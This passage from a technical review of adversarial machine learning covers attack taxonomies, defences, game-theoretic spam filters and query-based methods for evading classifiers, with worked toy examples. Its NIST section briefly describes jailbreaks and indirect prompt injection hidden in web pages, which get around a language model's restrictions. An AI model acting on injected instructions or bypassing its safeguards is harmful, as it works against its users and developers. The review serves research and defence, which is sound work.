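Two constraints define Φ in this case. The distance between x and x′ must not exceed a maximum, and each feature must stay between a lower and an upper bound. In an image, the bounds might keep every pixel between 0 and 255, or keep the background fixed so that only the object changes. For malware, the bounds can keep the program working. An attacker can safely add instructions that never run, but deleting instructions may break the program, so the lower bound for each instruction count is its original value.

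The general formula also covers poisoning, where D′ is the set of corrupted training points and G measures the damage they do to the classifier. This problem is harder because the classifier's parameters now depend on D′, so in principle the attacker has to retrain the classifier to evaluate each candidate.

### The defences proposed in 2006

Barreno and colleagues matched their classes of attack with possible defences. Against causative attacks, their main proposal was regularisation, a standard statistical technique that penalises complicated rules. Ordinary training looks for the rule with the smallest total error on the training data. Regularised training minimises

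total error + λ × complexity

where complexity can be as simple as the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much it counts. One weight of −4 adds 16 to that sum, while four weights of −1 add only 4, so training avoids extreme weights unless the data strongly support them. The defender can also build in prior knowledge about the task. In either case the training data have less influence on the final rule, and so does anyone who corrupts them.

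Constraining the filter also reduces the influence of legitimate data, so a heavily constrained filter adapts slowly to real changes in the mail. Loosening the constraint helps it adapt but makes it easier to mislead. The designer sets λ to balance these two problems, though no value avoids the tradeoff.

Regularisation also turned out to be relevant to evasion, though Barreno and colleagues had not listed it for that purpose. Before 2010, other researchers proposed linear filters with more even weights, so that a spammer would have to change more words. Biggio and Roli report that later regularisation methods with a firmer theoretical basis did significantly better than those early versions.

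Another proposal was randomisation, mainly as a defence against targeted attacks. An attacker who needs one particular input misclassified has to move the decision boundary just past it or find a gap in the boundary near it. This is harder if the boundary's position is partly random and the attacker gets imperfect feedback. Randomisation hinders an indiscriminate attacker less, because such an attacker can use any gap. Randomisation also raises the classifier's ordinary error rate, and Barreno and colleagues left open the problem of how much to use.

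They suggested hiding information as a defense against exploratory attacks in general, though they had doubts about how much of it could stay secret. They also considered feeding the attacker false information. A defender could make it appear that a certain intrusion would go undetected, then watch for anyone who tried it.

Finally, a defender might detect attacks without preventing them. After each round of training, the defender could test the classifier on known intrusions and close variants. An unusual number of misses would suggest poisoning. A sudden cluster of inputs near the decision boundary could indicate probing. Barreno and colleagues compared this with detecting port scans, in which intruders check a computer for open connections, and admitted that port scan detection had become an arms race.

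Five years later, Huang and colleagues reported working defences against their own poisoning attacks, but wrote that nobody had yet proposed a proven defence against evasion.

### The NIST taxonomy

NIST's voluntary guidelines contain the closest thing to an official classification. The final edition, from March 2025, treats predictive systems, such as spam filters and other classifiers, separately from generative systems, which produce text, images and other content.

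NIST keeps most of the older scheme for predictive systems. It divides attacks into training-time and deployment-time attacks, which correspond to the older categories of causative and exploratory attacks. It also keeps integrity, availability and privacy as the three goals, and white-box, gray-box and black-box as the levels of knowledge. Specificity is no longer a separate dimension, but it is still reflected in the term "targeted poisoning", which means poisoning intended to cause errors on a few chosen inputs.

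Descriptions of an attacker's capability have become much more detailed. NIST lists control of the training data, test data, model parameters and source code, as well as access to the model's answers. It also lists "label limit", meaning whether a poisoner can choose the labels of the corrupted examples. Control of the model was rarely a concern when each organisation trained its own filter, but many now download models trained by others, and a supplier can tamper with these before delivery.

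Some of the attacks are also new. In an energy-latency attack, the attacker sends inputs that make a model use excessive computing time, which harms availability without corrupting the training data. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues could describe an exploratory availability attack only as a search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to an input to trigger a chosen error. NIST calls backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data, although the red herring attack also relied on a difference between them.

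For generative models, NIST keeps the three goals and adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around the developer's restrictions on a model's outputs. An example is a "jailbreak", a prompt that causes a chatbot to give instructions it would normally refuse to give. Jailbreaks fit poorly under integrity as the early papers defined it, because the chatbot has not mistaken one class of input for another, and its answer may be accurate.

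The other large addition is prompt injection. Language models receive both instructions and data as text through the same channel, so an attacker can put instructions in text meant to serve as data. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in a web page or document that the model will read on someone else's behalf, and never communicates with the model directly. This requires a capability that NIST calls resource control, which has no counterpart in its list for predictive systems. Indirect prompt injection can serve any of the four goals.

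NIST is preparing a successor and released a draft on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December (NIST, 2026). The draft concentrates on agentic systems, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as running programs or browsing the web, and has a separate index of attacks on these systems. It still classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

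## The attacker as a player who calculates costs

Limiting the number of words a spammer can change ignores the fact that some changes cost the spammer more than others. Adding "campus" makes an advertisement slightly longer, while misspelling the product's name may lose customers. Dalvi and colleagues therefore assigned a cost to every change and a value to every outcome. The spammer in their model looks for the lowest-cost changes that will get the message past the filter, then decides whether the value of delivery exceeds that cost.

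### What each player wants

Each of the classifier's decisions has a value, U_C, that depends on the verdict and the message's true class. In the experiments, a correct decision was worth 1, a missed spam message −1, and a blocked legitimate message −10, −100 or −1,000. Measuring features can also have a cost, which is negligible for email but not in counter-terrorism, where gathering information takes staff and equipment.

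The attacker earns U_A when spam gets through, which was worth 20 in the experiments, and pays W(x, x′) to change message x into x′. This is the sum of the prices of the individual changes. Let A(x) be the version the attacker sends, C the classifier's verdict and y the true class. Each player tries to maximise an average over all messages:

classifier: U_C(C(A(x)), y) − cost of the features measured

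attacker: U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))

The players' interests conflict but are not exactly opposite. A spammer who spends 5 on a disguise loses 5, and the filter's owner gains nothing from it.

Game theorists usually solve such a game by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues proved that one always exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but they considered finding one intractable in general. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ possible messages and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible classifiers. The toy filter's seven words allow 128 messages and about 3 × 10³⁸ classifiers.

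The game is limited to one move each, starting from a naive Bayes filter that the designer trains on mail nobody has tampered with. The attacker works out the best response to that filter, and the designer then works out the best response to the attack.

### Finding the cheapest disguise

To get a message past a naive Bayes filter, the attacker has to close the gap between its score and the threshold. Suppose change j lowers the score by gⱼ and costs cⱼ, and let dⱼ be 1 if the attacker makes that change and 0 otherwise. The attacker's problem is to

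minimise Σ cⱼdⱼ, subject to Σ gⱼdⱼ ≥ gap

with at most one change to each feature. This is an integer program, because the attacker can't make half a change. Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage. The attacker uses it only if it costs less than delivery is worth.

The problem is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. An attacker who starts by making every possible change can save money by undoing some of them, and wants to undo the most expensive set without letting the score rise too far. Nobody knows a method that solves every large knapsack problem quickly.

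If every change to the toy stock tip costs 1, adding "campus" and "university" is still the best attack. Now suppose that adding a word costs 3, misspelling one costs 1, and the spammer wants to bring the score from 6 to below zero, which means removing at least 7 points. Adding both words would cost 6. Adding only "campus" and misspelling "start" and one other word would remove 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 points at a cost of 5.

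Choosing the changes with the best ratio of effect to cost also finds this answer, but it can fail in other cases. Suppose a spammer must remove four points, and one change removes three points at a cost of 2 while another removes four at a cost of 3. The first has the better ratio but removes too few points, so the spammer makes both changes at a total cost of 5, when the second alone would have been enough.

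Dalvi and colleagues instead used dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Let F(i, r) be the lowest cost of removing r points using only the first i features. If each feature allows one change, then

F(i, r) = the smaller of F(i − 1, r) and cᵢ + F(i − 1, r − gᵢ)

The first option leaves feature i alone, and the second pays for the change and looks up the cheapest way to remove the remaining points. For the toy filter, the costs are:

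| Points to remove | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | impossible |
| "University" also available | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| "Campus" also available | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The 5 in the bottom right corner is the cost of "campus", 3, plus the 2 from the row above for the other three points. The column for six points shows the cost of bringing the score down exactly to the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues' filter blocks only scores above the threshold, so "campus" and a misspelled "start" would be enough to pass it, at a cost of 4.

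The algorithm first rounds the log-odds to a grid, because in practice they are not whole numbers. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. When Dalvi and colleagues set the spammer's cost per character, finding the best attack took about half a second per email.

### Adjusting the filter for disguised spam

The designer now knows which disguise the attacker would choose for any message. Legitimate senders don't disguise their mail, so the only probability that needs correcting is how often a message occurs as spam:

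P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every original x for which A(x) = x′

The sum includes x′ if the attacker would have sent it unchanged, either because the plain filter already lets it through or because no disguise is worth making.

Suppose the toy filter receives the stock tip with both "campus" and "university" in it, from a spammer who can only add words, at a cost of 1 each. The original may have contained neither word, one or both. If "campus" occurs in one spam in 1,000 and "university" in one in 200, only one stock tip in 200,000 would contain both by chance. The spammer adds the missing words to all the others, so the version with both words is 200,000 times as common in spam as the plain filter estimates. The correction adds the logarithm of 200,000, about 12.2, to the plain filter's score of −1. The disguised tip now scores 11.2, well above the original's 6, because few legitimate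 messages contain both words.

With a real vocabulary, there are far too many possible original messages to list. Dalvi and colleagues used a lower bound that counts only those one change away from the received message. In the toy example, this reduces the count from 200,000 to 1,199, and the message still scores about 6.1.

They tested the method on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams sent to it. The simulated spammer could add up to 20 words, add words totalling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms from a lexical database. With a penalty of 10 for each false positive, the errors were:

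| Attack | Plain filter: spam missed / legitimate blocked | Adversary-aware filter: spam missed / legitimate blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 / 2 | – |
| Added words | 481 / 2 | 93 / 0 |
| Added characters | 477 / 2 | 94 / 0 |
| Synonyms | 408 / 2 | 164 / 1 |

Word insertion got every spam message past the plain filter, but the adversary-aware filter did about as well as if there had been no attack. Synonyms were less effective against the plain filter but did more damage to the adversary-aware one. A likely reason is that synonyms replace some of the words that identify a message as spam, while insertion leaves those words in place.

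The aware filter also blocked fewer legitimate messages. It works on the assumption that a spammer would have disguised any spam the plain filter could catch, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue, with both players relearning after each round of word insertion. Their strategies never stabilized, and the filter's average utility alternated between two values. In one round, the spammer adds the words that count most strongly as legitimate. After the filter is retrained on spam containing those words, they carry less weight as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer switches to others. Once the first set disappears from spam, retraining restores its weight, and the spammer goes back to it.

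### When the attacker behaves differently

All these gains depend on the defender knowing the attacker's costs, goals and strategy. Dalvi and colleagues accepted that such knowledge was unlikely in practice, but thought each player could make a rough guess. The toy filter shows how a wrong guess can matter.

Suppose the defender assumes that delivery is worth 20 to the spammer, when it is really worth 1. Adding the two words would cost 2, so the spammer sends the original stock tip. The aware filter delivers it, because the formula gives undisguised spam of this kind a probability of zero. The plain filter would have given it a score of 6 and blocked it.

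A spammer can also succeed by adding more words than necessary. If the filter has another word worth −4, say "lecture", the spammer can add it along with "campus" and "university", bringing the score to −5. Any two of the three words would have been enough, so a spammer who minimises costs would never send this version. The aware filter therefore doesn't recognise the message as disguised spam, so it uses the plain score and delivers it. The Ling-Spam results for the aware filter come entirely from mail altered by the assumed attacker, so they don't measure either kind of failure.

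### Training for the worst deletion

A designer who doesn't know the attacker's costs can prepare for the most harmful attack of a given size. In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) trained linear classifiers to withstand an adversary who deletes up to K features from each input by setting them to zero. A spammer can delete features by leaving words out or misspelling them.

Let y be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. The product y(w·x), called the margin, is then positive when the classifier is right, and larger when it is right by more. Globerson and Roweis started from the support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that penalises errors and narrow successes. The worst deletion removes the K features that contribute most to the margin. If sᵢ is the total contribution of those features in example i, training minimises

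½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ) + sᵢ)

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and C sets the balance between small weights and small losses. Leaving out sᵢ gives the ordinary SVM. The stock tip has a margin of 6 in the toy filter, and the worst single deletion, "start", reduces it to 4. Training with sᵢ discourages reliance on any few words. Adversarial training of deep networks later used the same scheme of minimising a worst-case loss.

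Although the adversary's choice depends on the weights, Globerson and Roweis showed that the whole problem is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve exactly. The program has a separate set of variables for each training example, so they considered it practical for roughly a thousand examples and a thousand features.

They tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits that an SVM found hard to tell apart, training on 50 images of each digit and deleting up to 150 of the 784 pixels from each test image. Both methods made more errors as more pixels were deleted, but the SVM's error rate rose faster. On a public spam collection, with only 50 training messages, the new method beat the SVM even when nothing was deleted. On mail from one author's mailbox, it beat the SVM until about 20 words were deleted, after which neither method was better than always guessing the more common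 class.

These tests were milder than the attack in the theory, because the researchers deleted features at random. They also chose K using separate data with the same amount of deletion as the test data, and a real defender would not have such data in advance. The method doesn't cover added words, so a filter trained this way has no specific protection against an attacker who adds "campus".

### Nash equilibrium between filter and senders

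Preparing for the worst case means assuming that the attacker wants whatever hurts the filter most. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, considered this too pessimistic. A fraudster wants to make money, and that is not the exact opposite of an email provider's wish to catch spam without losing legitimate mail. They gave each side its own cost to minimise:

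filter: Σ aᵢ · loss(w·x′ᵢ, yᵢ) + (ρ_F / 2)‖w‖²

senders: Σ bᵢ · loss(w·x′ᵢ, −1) + (ρ_S / 2n) Σ ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖²

The loss is small when a message's score fits the label paired with it. The filter is trained to produce scores that fit the true labels, while the senders, whom the model treats as a single player, want every message to look legitimate. The weights aᵢ and bᵢ set how much message i matters to each side, and n is the number of messages. The senders also incur a penalty based on the squared distance between the old and new versions of the messages, and ρ_S sets how large that penalty is.

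Both sides move at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a reasonable guide only if there is exactly one, since two players aiming for different equilibria can both do arbitrarily badly. Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games*, had already stated conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Kanzow later found a flaw in the proof. The corrected theorem requires both loss functions to have the same curvature and the two penalties to be large enough. If all messages matter equally and the filter uses logistic regression, it is sufficient that

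ρ_F × ρ_S ≥ 1

The easier it is for senders to change their mail, the more the designer must limit the size of the filter's weights. The condition is stricter than necessary. In experiments, runs from different starting points still reached the same equilibrium when the product was a quarter of the required size. When it was smaller still, some runs reached different equilibria or none.

Brückner and colleagues tested the resulting filters on four email collections, one of them with 169,612 messages from a commercial provider. They trained each filter on 400 old messages and tested it on later mail in chronological order, so the changes in the mail came from real senders rather than from the model. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of blocked messages that really were spam. Across 80 comparisons, the Nash version of the SVM was significantly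 better than the ordinary SVM in 65 and worse in 2. Against an SVM trained for worst-case deletion, it won 57 and lost 3. The worst-case version won 20 comparisons with the ordinary SVM and lost 30, which supports the complaint that worst-case training is too pessimistic.

The advantage nearly vanished on a collection covering only a few months, probably because the mail had hardly changed. It also shrank as the training set grew. The protection lowered performance when nobody attacked. On the provider's mail, the Nash version then had an F-measure of 0.924, against 0.957 for ordinary logistic regression. When the simulated senders played their equilibrium strategy, the Nash version scored 0.925 and logistic regression 0.912.

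The theory assumes that each side knows the other's cost function. In practice, Brückner and colleagues had trouble estimating ρ_S, the senders' cost of making changes. They tried to tune it on newer mail, where different values gave almost the same results, but the choice did matter on the later test mail. Training could also take up to 150 times as long as for an ordinary filter.

Their equilibrium is a single fixed filter, partly because they limited the defender to choosing the weights of one. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, allowed any rule that sorts a finite set of possible attacks into "attacker" and "normal". Their attacker earns a reward R(v) for attack v and pays a fixed cost if detected:

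attacker's payoff = R(v) − detection cost, if the defender flags v

In this game the defender has to randomise. If the defender uses a fixed rule that the attacker can predict, the attacker will choose the most rewarding attack that the rule misses. The defender will then want a different rule, much as in Dalvi and colleagues' repeated game. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that the defender needs to mix only simple rules, each flagging attacks whose reward exceeds some threshold. The attacker imitates the distribution of normal behaviour, but only among the most rewarding options. To calculate the mixture, the defender has to know that distribution and the reward for every attack.

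### When the attacker sees the filter first

Spammers can often test a filter before sending a campaign, which breaks the assumption that both sides move at once. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, warned that playing the Nash strategy is safe only if the attacker is rational, the equilibrium is unique and the attacker knows nothing about the chosen filter. They therefore studied a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the move. The defender chooses weights w, and the senders then choose the altered data D′ that minimise their own cost. The defender looks for

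w* = arg min over w of [the filter's highest cost over the senders' best responses to w]

The word "highest" covers cases where the senders have several equally good responses. One optimisation problem is now nested inside another, and such problems are hard to solve even when every formula is linear.

Brückner and Scheffer simplified the inner problem for senders who pay by squared distance. The best response to a linear filter then moves each message directly against the filter's weights:

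x′ᵢ = xᵢ − (n bᵢ / ρ_S) · slope · w

Here "slope" is the rate at which the senders' loss rises with the score, measured at the altered message. A word with twice the weight changes twice as much, and all changes are larger when ρ_S is small. The defender can substitute this equation into the outer problem, which leaves a single optimisation to solve. Standard software can find a solution that is better than its close neighbours, but it may miss a better one further away.

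The formula also requires every point in the feature space to correspond to a possible message. That isn't true of a filter that records only whether words are present, because no message has a value of 0.3 for "campus". The defender still has to know the senders' costs. In the Stackelberg game, the attacker knows the filter fully, whereas attackers with limited knowledge first have to learn about it from its outputs.

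### Replacing known costs with probabilities

In game theory, facts that both players know, and know that the other knows, are common knowledge. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, objected that rivals in security don't share their costs and beliefs in this way. Adversarial risk analysis helps only one side, here the defender, who treats the attacker's decision as uncertain and assigns probabilities to it. The corrected frequency of a message in spam becomes

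P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(attacker changes x into x′) · P(x | spam)

Dalvi and colleagues' formula is the special case in which each of the attacker's probabilities is 0 or 1. Intermediate values make the filter less brittle. Suppose the defender thinks that one spammer in 100 would send the stock tip undisguised. The message's score then falls by the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6, from 6 to 1.4, and the filter still blocks it. If the defender were certain that every spammer would disguise the tip, the filter would deliver it.

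To estimate the probabilities, the defender first describes the uncertainty about the attacker's gains, costs and expectations as probability distributions. A program then draws a possible attacker from these distributions and computes that attacker's best move. The main experiments repeat this 1,000 times. If 300 of the 1,000 simulated attackers change x into x′, the estimated probability of that change is 0.3.

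The attacker's expectation of being caught is the hardest part to model, because it depends on what the attacker thinks the defender will do, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues end this chain at the point where no more information is available and use a deliberately vague distribution there.

They compared their filter with naive Bayes when a spammer could insert up to two words. On the Ling-Spam collection, naive Bayes missed all the spam and the new filter missed 5.7%, both with false positive rates of about 4%. On a collection from the company Enron, naive Bayes again missed all the spam and the new filter missed 30.5%.

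Another experiment tested the objection to assuming common knowledge. The researchers made the attacker's expectation of being caught differ from the value the defender assumed. When the difference was small, their filter and its game-theoretic counterpart performed about equally well, provided the defender hadn't assumed too much uncertainty. When it was large, the game-theoretic filter lost accuracy, but theirs stayed above 89%. They acknowledged that this test favoured their method, because the simulated attacker's beliefs came from the same family of distributions that the filter used. With a different kind of variation, their filter's accuracy still stayed above 87%.

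The experiment varied only that one belief, and the attacker otherwise had the goals and options that the defender expected. The method also needs a lot of computation. With n words there are up to 2ⁿ possible manipulations, so the researchers limited the spammer to one or two insertions. They reduced the computation further by sampling the possible originals. Using half of them typically halved the running time and reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 90.5% in the one-word test. The filter accounts only for attacks on the defender's list. In these experiments the list contained only insertions, so the filter assigned no probability to a spammer misspelling "start".

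## Attacks that learn by querying the classifier

Most of the game models assume that the attacker already knows the filter. A spammer without that knowledge can still send messages and observe which ones arrive. Each message then becomes a labelled example, and the spammer can use these examples to learn how the filter classifies messages, much as the filter was trained on labelled examples of spam.

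### Training one filter on another's answers

Graham-Cumming tried this on POPFile, a Bayesian filter he had written, and presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in 2004. He recalls in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* that he began by adding random words to a short spam message, without feedback. Only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

He then gave the attacker feedback. According to Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), he sent himself the same message 10,000 times, adding a fixed number of random words each time. Each message contained a web bug, a remote image that the recipient's email program fetches from the sender's server, so he could tell when one had got through. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the successful copies, which gave him a small set of words that could get spam past the first filter.

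The words Graham-Cumming found included "Berkshire" and "Marriott". A participant in the mailing list thread *spam classification breaker* guessed that he had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Such words help an attacker get past one person's filter but probably not anyone else's.

Graham-Cumming wrote that the attack worked but was impractical. It took 10,000 messages to learn words for a single mailbox, and the attacker gets no feedback if the email program doesn't load remote images. In a reply in the same thread, Graham-Cumming (2004) described an easier source of words, the web pages on which the target's email address appears. His filter rated about 40% of the uncommon words he found near his own address as purely legitimate. This was less effective than querying, but he considered it practical.

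His querying method also wasted most of its messages. If a message with 50 random words is blocked, some of those words may still have lowered its score, and the attacker can't tell which. Lowd and Meek pointed out this weakness and designed attacks that begin by finding a message at the filter's threshold, where a single word can change the verdict.

### Lowd and Meek's problem

Dalvi and colleagues had assumed that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly. Lowd and Meek called this unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). In their model, the attacker knows the features but not the weights, and starts with one input the classifier labels malicious and one it labels legitimate. The attacker can query the classifier with any other input but sees only the label.

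The attacker also has an ideal input b, such as the email that makes the best sales pitch. The cost of sending x instead is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all inputs that the classifier labels legitimate. The attacker succeeds by finding a legitimate-labelled input that costs at most k times this minimum, for some fixed k.

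The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features n and in the length of a full description of the classifier and the two starting inputs. A polynomial such as n² grows far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. With 100 features, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

Lowd and Meek called this adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE), although the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct the whole classifier. The attacker needs only one input that gets past the classifier and still serves the attacker's purpose well, and can find it without learning most of the decision boundary. Unlike PAC learning, ACRE doesn't depend on a distribution of inputs.

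Some classifiers resist any such attack. Suppose a classifier labels everything malicious except two inputs, and the attacker starts with the one that is less useful to them. Every other query returns "malicious", so the attacker can find the more useful one only by guessing, which could take exponentially many attempts. Lowd and Meek therefore focused on linear classifiers, which include the common spam filters.

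### Measuring weights with line searches

Lowd and Meek's attack on a linear classifier starts with a sign witness, a pair of inputs that differ in one feature and receive different labels. To find one, the attacker takes two inputs with different labels and changes the first into the second, one feature at a time. The label must change at some step, so the search takes at most n queries, where n is the number of features.

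In the toy filter, for example, a spammer might start with a legitimate email that contains "campus" and "university" and none of the stock tip's words. Removing "campus" and then "university" raises the score from −7 to −3 and then to 0, and the message still passes. Adding "year" raises the score to 1, and the filter blocks the message. The last two messages differ only in "year", so "year" must have a positive weight.

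If features can take any numerical value, the attacker can then measure the weights. Multiplying all the weights and the threshold by the same positive number doesn't change any of the classifier's verdicts, so the attacker can treat the weight of the witness feature as 1 or −1. A binary search on that feature finds a point almost exactly on the boundary, and moving the feature one unit from there puts the input's score about 1 away from the threshold.

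The attacker then changes each of the other features in turn, doubling the change until the label flips, then using binary search to narrow down the point where it flips. If a change of t units covers the distance of 1, the feature's weight has a magnitude of 1/t. For example, a feature that flips the label after a quarter of a unit has four times the weight of the witness feature.

If cost is linear and features can be changed without limit, the best attack changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost. Suppose the score has to fall by 6. A feature with weight 4 and unit cost 3 must change by 1.5 units, at a total cost of 4.5, while a feature with weight 3 and unit cost 1 must change by 2 units, at a total cost of 2. Lowd and Meek proved that, for any positive ε, an attacker can use polynomially many queries to find an attack whose cost is within a factor of 1 +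 ε of the minimum.

### Yes-or-no features

A line search is impossible if each feature records only whether a word is present. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a sign witness exists for a given word is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is true even for an attacker who can read all the weights.

The proof uses the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. For example, a filter might block any message whose word weights total more than 11, with three words weighing 3, 5 and 9 and a fourth weighing 0.5. No combination of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to 11, so adding the fourth word never changes whether a message is blocked. If the threshold is 12 instead, a message with the words weighing 3 and 9 passes, but adding the fourth word gets it blocked. Finding out whether the fourth word matters therefore means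 solving the subset sum problem, which is hard when there are many words.

Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts with a legitimate message and treats it as a heavily altered version of the spam the attacker wants to send. It then reduces the number of changes by undoing any that aren't needed to get past the classifier, and by replacing two changes with one new change whenever the message would still pass. It stops when neither step works.

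Against the toy filter, the search might run as follows:

| Step | Remaining changes to the stock tip | Number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the legitimate email | remove all five words, add "campus" and "university" | 7 | −7 |
| Undo both additions | remove all five words | 5 | 0 |
| Put back "bang" and "portfolio", add "campus" | remove "start", "winner" and "year", add "campus" | 4 | −2 |
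| Put back "start" | remove "winner" and "year", add "campus" | 3 | 0 |
| Put back "winner" and "year", add "university" | add "campus" and "university" | 2 | −1 |

The spammer sees only that each of these messages passes, never the scores, but still ends up with the best possible disguise.

If every change counts equally, the algorithm never ends with more than twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose the best disguise makes m changes that together lower the score by the required amount g. The strongest of them must contribute at least g/m. Now suppose the algorithm has stopped with more than 2m changes. Every change is necessary, so leaving out any one makes the total fall short of g. At least 2m changes remain, and if 2m of them are grouped into m pairs, at least one pair must contribute less than g/m. Replacing that pair with the strongest change from the best disguise would still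 get the message through, so the algorithm would have made that swap instead of stopping. The full proof also deals with changes that the two disguises share.

### The test on Hotmail filters

Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on their two Hotmail filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. They limited the attacker to one of three word lists, each a small part of the filters' nearly 290,000 features: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list, counting each added or disguised word as one change.

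| Word list | Filter | Median changes | Median excess over minimum cost | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 13.6% | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 16.7% | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 10.5% | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10.8% | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 12.0% | 23,000 | 755,000 |
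| Random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 15.8% | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The number of changes was never more than 50% above the minimum, although the theorem allows 100%. Using the smaller lists avoided most of the queries but required a few more changes. Against naive Bayes, the attacker needed more changes and had to test more possible changes because the weights are less extreme.

These figures leave out the runs in which the attacker found no sign witness and so couldn't start the attack. This happened in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs. At this stage the attacker could swap only words in the body of the two starting emails, and other features, such as those in the headers, sometimes determined the classification on their own. Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could get around this by changing the subject line or starting with another pair of emails, but they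 didn't test either.

### Lists of good words

A spammer with many different advertisements would prefer a single list of words that works for all of them. In their companion study of good word attacks, Lowd and Meek measured how many words it would take to get half of the blocked spam past each filter.

They first tried passive attacks, which use no queries. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already doing it. Common English words helped, but the attacker usually needed over 1,000 of them. Words common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, though the attacker had to choose the right source. Reuters news articles were the best source against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy.

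The active attacks begin with a sign witness, which provides a message that the filter barely blocks. The first-N attack adds one dictionary word at a time to this message and keeps the words that get it through, until it has N of them. With the toy filter, the message containing only "year" scores 1, and adding "campus" lowers the score to −3.

A weak word would pass the same test. If "minutes" had a weight of −1, it would lower the score to 0, and the message would get through. The best-N attack separates strong words from weak ones by first adding a spam-like word. With "start" added, the message scores 3. Adding "minutes" then lowers the score only to 2, so the filter blocks the message, but adding "campus" instead lowers the score to −1, and the message gets through.

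| Attack | Naive Bayes: words needed (queries) | Maximum entropy: words needed (queries) |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. By this reasoning, the personal filters that Graham favoured are poor targets.

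They also tested possible defences. Training the maximum entropy filter with stronger regularisation forced the attacker to add 60% to 100% more words, but the filter remained easier to attack than naive Bayes. Random errors in the filter's answers would defeat the algorithms as written, but an attacker could repeat each query and average the results. Graham-Cumming thought active attacks were trivial to stop by withholding feedback, such as web bugs and non-delivery reports. That doesn't help a public email service, where the attacker can open an account and see which messages reach the inbox.

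Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. In one test, adding up to 100 good words to spam reduced the amount blocked by 62.5% to 99.9%, depending on the filter and the attack. After they retrained the filters on correctly labelled examples of the altered spam, the filters blocked almost as much of it as they had blocked before the attack, or slightly more. But the simulated attacker didn't query the retrained filters for new words, so the test covers only one round of attack and retraining. Lowd and Meek wrote that they assumed, and hoped, that a filter's owner could retrain faster than spammers could find new lists of good words.

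### Classifiers with curved boundaries

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory from linear classifiers to every classifier for which either the malicious or the legitimate inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a ball but not in a ring. One such classifier is an anomaly detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour.

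Reconstructing a convex boundary can take exponentially many queries, but the attacker doesn't need to reconstruct it. Suppose the malicious set is convex and the cost is the weighted sum of feature changes that Lowd and Meek used. The inputs with cost at most C form a diamond shape around the ideal input, with 2D corners for D features. At each corner, only one feature differs from the ideal input.

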